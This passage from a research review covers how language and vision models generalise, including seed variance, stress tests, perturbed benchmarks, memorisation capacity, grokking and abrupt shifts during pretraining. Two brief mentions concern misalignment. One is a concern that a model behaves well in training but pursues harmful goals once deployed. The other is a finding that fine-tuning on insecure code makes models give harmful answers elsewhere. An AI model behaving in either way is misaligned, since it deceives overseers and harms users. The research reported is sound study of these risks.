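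More varied training data helped more clearly than more data of the same kind. Ginjala and colleagues also changed how strongly the model compresses its audio, and compared how much this and the seed each affected measures of fairness between groups of speakers. With 460 hours of clean recordings, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, including more difficult recordings, the seed had the larger effect in only 6. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds. An experiment that changed the mix of recordings but not their number was too small to show whether the mix itself made the difference.

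### Do the differences disappear in larger models?

These findings might apply mainly to small or specialised models. All good language models approximate the same distribution of text, so they should become more alike as they improve, whatever their random seeds.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, give some support for this view. They pretrained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely the same across seeds. The two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters, also had sudden jumps in their training loss, which a developer could have noticed without a stress test.

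The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about 62%. This disagreement may overstate how much their learned rules differ, because small models guess on many questions and their guesses will often differ.

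*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that these same models assign to the next token. Early in training, all the models learned how common each word is, and their predictions became more alike. When they began to use the surrounding words, their predictions moved sharply apart. The larger models then slowly became more similar again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions for rare words stayed especially variable. Average loss fell throughout training, so it did not reveal these changes.

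Other evidence suggests that scale reduces these differences. Two BiT models disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet photographs, half the figure for ResNet-50. Three runs of the larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the speech model spanned 2.66 points on Common Voice, although three runs would tend to span a smaller range than six anyway. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports an average disagreement of 0.061, on a scale from 0 to 1, between three seeds on tests of grammar. The models tended to disagree more on the grammatical patterns where they were less accurate.

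In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, so a developer who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump in ability that was partly due to luck.

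Zhao and colleagues took two sizes of Qwen2.5, a released language model, and reset part of each network to new random parameters 80 times. They retrained all the copies on news text mixed with 10% exam questions from MMLU. Some copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. But copies of the larger model also split into two groups when the training data contained fewer exam questions. The larger model made five passes over the data and the smaller one made two, so size may not explain the whole difference.

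Larger models therefore seem to agree more on a given task, but they may still disagree on a task that is hard for them. It is uncertain how far this applies to today's largest models, because the largest models that these studies pretrained repeatedly from scratch had 410 million parameters. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute lists how random initialisation affects generalisation among its open questions. The institute is concerned that a model could behave as intended throughout training and then pursue harmful goals once in use.

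Variation between seeds can reveal that a task is underspecified, but a lack of variation can't rule this out. Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn, so every run may learn the same shortcut. Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. They removed all training photographs of waterbirds over land and of landbirds over water, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, below the 50% expected from guessing.

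### Stress tests

If the training data do not determine the right rule, developers need other information. Some researchers look for warning signs inside the network, but the more established methods use new data or knowledge about the task.

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test measures accuracy separately for different groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. A shifted test uses inputs from a different source, such as photographs from a camera that took none of the training images. A contrastive test changes one detail that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "doctor" with another profession in a sentence, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

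Developers can design a stress test only for a failure they already suspect. Passing one test is also weak evidence that a model will pass others, because accuracies on different stress tests in the BERT experiment were mostly weakly correlated. Two runs of the same training procedure can give different results, so developers need to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the model. Running stress tests does not lower a model's accuracy, but the model that does best on them may not have the highest held-out score.

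### Training on the worst-performing group

Developers can also use group information during training. In the original Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but there are some exceptions. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. An ordinary network can average 97.3% on this task while getting only 72.6% of waterbirds over land right. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence on the result. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead chooses the parameters θ that solve

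minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

This protects the model against changes in how common each group is (*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, 2025).

Minimising the largest group loss fails on its own for large networks. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that such networks can fit every training example, including those in the rarest group. The loss is then close to zero for all groups, so minimising the largest loss changes little, and the network still does badly on new examples from the rare group. When they also stopped training early or used a stronger penalty on large parameters, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

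The method requires a group label for every training example, so developers must know the shortcut in advance. They also need enough examples where the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers when data were scarce and the shortcut almost always worked. The validation sets contained so few examples where it failed that choosing a model or its settings became unreliable. An automated tool for finding the groups also performed poorly when one group was very small.

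Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent of the five methods and the only one that needs no group labels. It makes small changes to images that reverse the classifier's decision, which can reveal a shortcut. It then adds images changed this way to the training data to reduce the classifier's reliance on that shortcut.

### Training several models that use different features

If the training data contain no exceptions at all, Group DRO has no rare group to work with. Lee and colleagues developed a method called DivDis for this case. It trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network:

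1. Each head learns to give the correct labels on the training data.
2. On unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, training makes the heads' predictions as statistically independent as possible. In the cow example, one head might then go by the animal and the other by the background.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head with the best accuracy on them.

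The second step is meant to make the heads independent, because two heads that always give opposite answers could still be using the same feature. On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, DivDis with 16 labelled images scored 82.4% on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary ensemble.

DivDis doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but the unlabelled images must include cases where it fails, such as a cow on sand. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one. The method is also not always the most accurate. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method that gives extra weight to examples a first model got wrong scored 81.1% when the researchers used group labels to choose its settings, and 40.6% when they did not.

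Researchers have proposed other ways to make models differ. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains a second model to fit the training data while disagreeing with the first on out-of-distribution inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that needs no separate out-of-distribution data. Teney and colleagues use each model's input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the output most. They penalise pairs of models whose gradients point along the same line, so that the models respond to different changes in an image. Since many such changes would be meaningless noise, they add a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the kinds of variation found in natural images. Someone must still choose between the resulting models, and they stress that this can't be done using held-out accuracy without further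 assumptions.

Whether avoiding a shortcut lowers average accuracy depends on the shortcut. If the task is merely underspecified, another rule fits the training data equally well, so a model can in principle avoid the shortcut without losing held-out accuracy. But the ink in the skin photographs carries information that the rest of the image lacks, so training several models will not produce one that ignores the ink and still matches the best held-out score.

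## What do altered and unfamiliar questions reveal?

Stress tests for language models often start with a question the model can already answer. Researchers then change something that shouldn't affect how to solve it, or ask for a longer case of the same procedure. A model that has learned the general method should still succeed. But a lower score does not by itself show that the model lacks the method, because the altered question may be harder or badly written.

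### How researchers alter a question

Suppose the original question is "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs. How many eggs does she have?" These are the usual ways to alter it:

| Alteration | Example | Correct answer | Other possible reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 17 boxes of 36 pens. How many pens does he have? | 612 | The arithmetic is harder |
| Paraphrase | If Mia buys 4 boxes with 6 eggs in each, how many eggs is that? | 24 | The new wording may be less clear |
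| Irrelevant addition | The same question, plus "Two of the boxes are blue." | 24 | The question is longer, and the detail may seem to matter |
| Longer case of the same procedure | Mia buys 5 crates, each holding 4 boxes of 6 eggs. | 120 | More steps give more chances to slip |
| Question written after training | A new question for the same kind of exam | Varies | The new exam may be harder |

For the first kind, researchers usually write a template with blanks for the names and numbers. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the answers, so one template can produce thousands of variants.

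Models may score lower on new questions because the questions are harder, so their results need to be compared with people's. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition. Human competitors did better on the 2025 edition, so the models' drop is unlikely to be due to harder questions and is more plausibly due to contamination with the 2024 questions. Even new questions may be too familiar, however. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, argues that developers no longer need a test's questions to train for it, because they can generate similar data from a description of the test.

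### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can have the same accuracy on a test but differ in how many templates they solve completely. Suppose a test has 100 templates with ten variants of each, and both models have an accuracy of 90%. Model A solves all ten variants of 90 templates and none of the variants of the other ten. Model B has an independent 90% chance of solving each variant, so it solves all ten variants of only about 35 templates (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

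The two models need different remedies. A fails on ten particular kinds of question, which a developer can identify and add to the training data. B can fail on any question, but taking the majority answer across five paraphrases of a question raises its accuracy to about 99%. Doing the same for A doesn't improve its accuracy. The number of fully solved templates therefore doesn't show which model has learned more, because B may have learned all 100 methods but apply them inconsistently.

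A and B also have different margins of error. B's 1,000 answers are independent, so its margin is about 1.9 percentage points. A's ten answers to each template are always the same, so they provide no more information than one answer, and its margin is about 5.9 points.

### GSM-Symbolic and later tests

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, which made template tests well known. They wrote 50 variants of each of 100 questions from the school mathematics test GSM8K, changing the names and numbers. Across 25 models, they reported a consistent decline in accuracy on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate version, adding a single irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

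Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of these models on the new names and numbers, using a method that treats variants of the same question as related. Only 8 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it wrote a program to do the calculation. For two others, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data. The other 12 models may still have been slightly affected, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop. But the results don't support a general claim that language models cannot reason.

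*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 100 questions, altered at up to five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered questions, then accuracy for each alteration, weighted so that questions with more changed text count for more.

| Model | Unaltered | Paraphrase | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentences | Padding | Conflicting instructions |
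|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 47.2% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 56.1% |

Harmless changes, including the irrelevant sentences that had caused so much trouble in 2024, barely affected the two strongest models. All four models did worse when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as a command to ignore the problem as stated. That may not be a failure to generalise, because a user who adds an instruction may want the model to follow it.

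Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable. The models flagged missing information more than 90% of the time, but three of the four flagged an impossible premise only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. The instruction to give a final number may have discouraged objections, although the models usually still objected when information was missing.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

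*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings on a simpler question. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers filled in four pairs of small numbers and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, with an average accuracy of 48%. The repeated trials show that these swings were not just randomness in how the model picks its words.

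Control questions ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. They began with the same sentence about Alice but asked how many siblings she has, or how many girls there are in total. The second control has the same answer as the main question, M + 1. Models that nearly always failed the main question did well on the controls, and their accuracy there hardly varied with the numbers. These models could therefore read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they did not reliably combine these steps when asked about her brother.

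Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, did better but were still inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a version about friends instead of siblings. Scores on standard tests predicted these results poorly. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output) scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but 0.3% on the friends problem. Another model of the same size, s1.1-32B, scored lower on MATH-500, at 89.0%, but reached 69.8% on the friends problem.

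This is good evidence that a model with a high test score can still fail much easier questions. It is weaker evidence about how common such failures are, because it comes from a few closely related templates and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety the main limitation of their approach. The scores of the closed models o3-mini and o1-preview varied little and averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones, though contamination could have raised them.

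### Scoring stability one example at a time

Average accuracy can stay the same even if a model's answers to individual questions change, because new errors can cancel out new successes. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, therefore compare a model's responses to different versions of the same prompt. They vary the politeness, spacing, punctuation, length and sentence form of each prompt, then measure how far the response differs from the response to the original. If d₁ to dₖ are the differences for k versions, each on a scale where 1 is the maximum, the instability of that prompt is

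s = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²) / k)

The model's score is the average of s over all prompts, and lower is better. Squaring the differences stops positive and negative changes from cancelling. Omar and colleagues calculate separate scores for changes in wording, meaning, confidence and the tendency to imitate the style of the prompt.

They tested 11 models on 96 prompts. The most stable model depended on the measure:

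| Model | Instability of wording | Instability of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.414 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.312 | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.120 |

Among older open models, larger versions were at least as unstable as smaller ones on most measures. But none of these scores depend on whether a response is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a perfect score of 0, and one that gives the right answer in different words gets a worse score. The scores can identify prompts worth checking, but the study gives no evidence that they predict errors better than test accuracy does.

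### How far models can extend a simple rule

Another approach keeps the rule fixed and makes the task longer. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) tested 126 model variants on counting repeated letters, as in "a, a, a, a". The test starts with 16 sequences of around 32 letters and moves to longer ones while the average error stays below 5% of the target length. Once the error is higher, the test narrows down the length at which the model became unreliable.

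Every model failed on inputs far shorter than the longest it can accept. Models typically counted perfectly up to some length, then gave round numbers, such as 500, that could be far from the correct count. Changing the letter or the separator changed this length for several models, which suggests they had not learned a fully general way to count. Reasoning variants used several times as many tokens but often did little better. Counting capacity was weakly to moderately related to scores on science, programming and abstract reasoning benchmarks, so the test measures something that those benchmarks mostly do not.

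Dai and Fan's conclusion that the models only imitate rule-following goes further than the evidence. The models had no tools and had to answer with a single number, and people also lose count of hundreds of identical letters unless they mark them off. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models solved about 1% of the longest problems unaided and 88% when they could run code. Dai and Fan's test shows that models fail when working alone, but not that a system with tools would fail at the same task.

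### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about such failures concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The player moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length without changing the rules. Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models for complete lists of moves. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon approached zero. Including the algorithm in the prompt did not improve it. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

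Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment partly measured how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes roughly 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that some of the models could produce. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short. Lawsen ran only a few trials asking for a program that solves 15 disks, but the models nearly always succeeded. The larger versions of River Crossing, another puzzle in the original study, were impossible because the boat was too small, yet the models received a zero for not solving them.

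Shojaee and colleagues then removed the impossible puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks, but defended their conclusion. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before reaching any output limit. They also argued that a correct program proves little, since the models had probably seen the standard solution in training.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain failures on Tower of Hanoi by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so output limits don't explain its failures there. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs of passengers but had most trouble with four or five pairs in a smaller boat, which shows that a puzzle's size is an unreliable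 measure of its difficulty.

Even a genuine failure at eight disks need not mean that a model cannot reason. If a model gets each move right with an independent probability of 99.9%, it will complete 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple calculation did not fit real errors well, and proposed that small inaccuracies build up until they push the model to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go, q. When q = 2, it reduces to

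accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 11% at length 300. A steep fall can thus result from the same small imprecision at every length, with no point at which reasoning stops.

The formula fitted most results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed completely in one case. A good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is correct. Some Tower of Hanoi results also remain puzzling. For example, one model made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

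### What control questions are needed

A drop in accuracy is informative only if the altered questions differ from the originals only in the intended way. When the alteration adds irrelevant information, the main concern is that it also makes the question longer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) therefore compares questions that contain a misleading clause with ones that contain neutral filler of the same length. When the altered questions need an extra calculation, it pads the originals with a clause that needs none. A similar control for changed numbers would keep the new numbers in the same range as the old ones.

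The altered questions must also have a clear answer. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports GSM-Symbolic variants that a model got wrong with all three methods tested, and suggests giving them to people to find out whether the questions are ambiguous. For puzzles, a program can check that a solution exists.

Tests on long tasks require a further control to separate errors in choosing a step from errors in carrying it out. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and makes it write both the next move and the resulting position. A wrong move points to an error in applying the strategy, while a correct move followed by a wrong position points to an error in keeping track of the disks.

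### Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

Even a well-controlled test covers only one kind of change. Scores on different out-of-distribution tests tend to rise together, but perhaps only because better models do better on everything. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed this effect in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on MNLI or a similar dataset of sentence pairs, and measured accuracy on the in-distribution test and seven other tests at several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

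For each of the seven tests, a fitted curve predicts the score from the in-distribution score. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. For example, if checkpoints with 85% in-distribution accuracy usually get 60% on a test, one that gets 66% has a residual of +6 points. The partial correlation between two tests is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if checkpoints that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do so on the other.

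Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between tests. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not get stronger with model size. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a second but 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%.

General ability carries over to some extent. When trained on MNLI, the largest OPT model beat the three smaller ones on six of the seven other tests. But if two checkpoints have the same in-distribution accuracy, a better score on one unfamiliar test is little reason to expect a better score on another. The study covers a single task, models with at most 32 billion parameters and fine-tuning on no more than 128 examples, so larger models with more varied training may behave differently.

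## When do large models memorise, and when do they generalise?

Altered questions can show that a model has memorised some of its answers, but not why it memorised them instead of learning a rule. That depends partly on the model's capacity, meaning how much information it can store compared with how much its training data contain. It also depends on the stage of training, since a model can go from memorised answers to a general rule, and sometimes back again, while its ordinary test scores hardly change.

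### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression. If a model assigns a text the probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits. A text with a probability of 1 in 1,024 therefore takes about 10 bits. If training reduces the bits needed to store a text, the model has gained information about that text.

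Some of that information is general knowledge. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. A model that can do arithmetic would need few bits for this answer even if it had never trained on the text. To subtract such knowledge, they use a reference model that has trained on far more data:

memorisation of x = log₂(p_model(x) / p_reference(x)), or zero if this is negative

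If the reference model gives a text a probability of 1/1,024 and the model under study gives it 1/4, the model has memorised 10 − 2 = 8 bits of it.

Random text makes the measurement simpler because it has no pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount of information a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not go into memorisation.

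At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can store 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. But the rate depends on the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method to a different family of small transformers and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the same model could store only 147 megabytes. Their models learned one random label for each input, while Morris and colleagues' models learned every token in a string. The architectures also differed, and neither study shows which difference matters.

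Other estimates lie in between. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits for artificial facts. All these figures are lower limits, since a model might store more with a better training method.

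### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. The models memorised small amounts of text. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new text rose. Once the text exceeded capacity, this loss fell quickly and memorisation declined. This is another case of double descent, caused here by adding data instead of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common, which also helps it predict new text. The timing of the fall in loss fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

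Current language models train on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per training token, so it can't have memorised most of the text. But that is an average, and the model still has enough capacity to memorise passages that occur many times, such as software licences or leaked test questions.

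The ratio of capacity to data also predicts how well an outsider can use a passage's loss to guess whether a model trained on it. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula to their results and tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scoring the guesses on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For three sizes of training set, the formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the observed scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models that train on 100 or more tokens per parameter, it predicts 0.5, which helps explain why loss did little better than guessing in the contamination tests by Lau and colleagues. An unusually low loss may still identify a passage that occurred many times in training, but not a typical one.

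### Grokking

A model large enough to memorise its training data may still learn the underlying rule. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. If that number is 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 − 97 = 13. The numbers from 0 to 96 form 97² = 9,409 ordered pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 of them for training and the other 7,527 for testing.

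A small network can soon get all the training pairs right while doing little better than guessing on new ones. If training continues, its test accuracy can later jump to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this jump and gave it its name. A developer would normally stop training before the jump, because the early results look like textbook overfitting.

Grokking requires an intermediate amount of data. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), networks learning addition modulo 113 grokked when they trained on 30% to 50% of all pairs. With 60% or more they generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% they hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes over the data.

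One explanation of grokking is that networks memorise quickly, but memorising needs larger parameters than the rule does. Weight decay therefore gradually favours the rule, even after the network fits every training pair. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks can also grok without weight decay. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers a different one. Early in training, a network behaves much like a simpler model that can only combine a fixed set of features. The paper proves that such a model, if it treats all numbers alike, can't do well on modular addition unless it trains on at least a constant fraction of all pairs. Later the features change, and the network can then learn the rule from far fewer pairs.

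Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorising and learning the rule. They trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half of all pairs for training, and measured how long each size took to fit random labels that contained the same amount of information. For the prime 113, the 6,328 training pairs have labels of about 6.85 bits each, or about 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise these labels.

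Some models above this size still generalised without delay. Consistent grokking began only at about the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. Across ten primes, this crossover size had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye's fitted curves implied that no model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. They found a few exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

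Memorisation is therefore not a stage that every model must pass through. Morris and colleagues also use the word "grokking" for the improvement they observed once the data exceeded their models' capacity and the models could no longer memorise all of it. By contrast, a network that groks modular addition has already fitted every training example before it improves.

### Anti-grokking

Most experiments on grokking stop soon after test accuracy jumps. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained networks for up to 10 million steps. In one network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. They call this fall anti-grokking. Chance accuracy for ten digits is 10%, so this network kept part of what it had learned, although they describe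 the fall as a collapse to chance.

A transformer trained on modular addition also lost its test accuracy. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report a third case, a GPT-2-style model that must combine two facts to answer a question. Weight decay reduced the fall in test accuracy in the digit network but did not prevent it.

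A network can score near-perfectly on the training data and poorly on the test data both before grokking and after anti-grokking. Prakash and Martin distinguish the two states by unusual patterns in the weights, which they call correlation traps. This matters to someone who receives only a finished model. A developer with a clean held-out set and saved checkpoints can see test accuracy fall and return to an earlier checkpoint, so held-out accuracy can still detect anti-grokking.

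The set-ups were also extreme. Prakash and Martin initialised the digit network with parameters eight times their usual size, to encourage grokking, and trained it for millions of steps on a tiny dataset. A language model trains on most of its text only about once, so these experiments are weak evidence about what happens in pretraining.

### Grokking in a mixture-of-experts model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore record the route a training passage takes through the model.

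Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, benchmark accuracy began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised many passages. The delay was longer for material that the model took longer to fit. They call this delayed improvement local grokking because different groups of passages go through it at different times.

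During the delay, the routes kept changing while the loss did not. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two passages' routes by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of experts into the other. This distance fell, so different passages increasingly shared the same routes. They also measured how smoothly a passage's route runs from one layer to the next, and this consistency rose. Across checkpoints, the correlation with benchmark accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency, depending on the area. The correlation between validation loss and accuracy ranged from −0.58 to 0.55, although it should be strongly negative if the loss is a useful measure.

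Developers could use the routes to monitor generalisation without any test questions, but the evidence is thin. There were at most ten checkpoints, and the correlations exclude those from before accuracy began to rise steadily. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other. A low loss also doesn't prove memorisation in Morris and colleagues' sense, because some passages are easy to predict. To chart the delays, Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, which guarantees a late rise for some groups.

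### Sudden changes during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found much less orderly behaviour when they examined more checkpoints. They studied OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both families publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Wen and colleagues wrote six kinds of simple test, most of which set a shallow pattern against the intended rule:

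| Test | What the prompt contains | Example question | Answer from the shallow pattern | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with swapped labels, so that praise counts as negative | "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations whose solution is always 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
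| Surprising truths | Claims that are obviously true or obviously false, correctly labelled | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| Intuitive answers | No examples | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Who is your doctor? | None defined | That person's doctor |

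The best example comes from the test with successive answers. OLMo3 32B got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each checkpoint had trained on only about 1% more text than the one before. The test has 494 questions, so the choice of questions could shift a score of 81% by only about 3.5 points either way.

Wen and colleagues call these jumps mode-hopping and report them in both model families. In one persona test, OLMo3 32B could name the historical figure about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each persona has only five questions, so a change on one of them can move the score a lot, which makes the swings less striking.

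Larger models generalised more often, but not reliably. On a letter-counting task with repeated answers, OLMo3 7B scored near 0% throughout pretraining. The 32B model followed the intended rule more often but could suddenly stop doing so. When Wen and colleagues compared checkpoints trained with the same amount of computation, the larger models had no advantage over the smaller ones.

The jumps also affected fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When Wen and colleagues repeated this training from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run, some of the resulting models became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

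### Which explanations Wen and colleagues ruled out

They first checked whether all scores jump about like this. On ten ordinary datasets, with prompts of the same form, accuracy stayed steady throughout pretraining, so general noise is an unlikely explanation. Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the jumps because their labels are correct. A model can then classify a favourable film review correctly either by using a memorised link between praise and the word "positive" or by working out the task from the examples, and its score doesn't show which it did.

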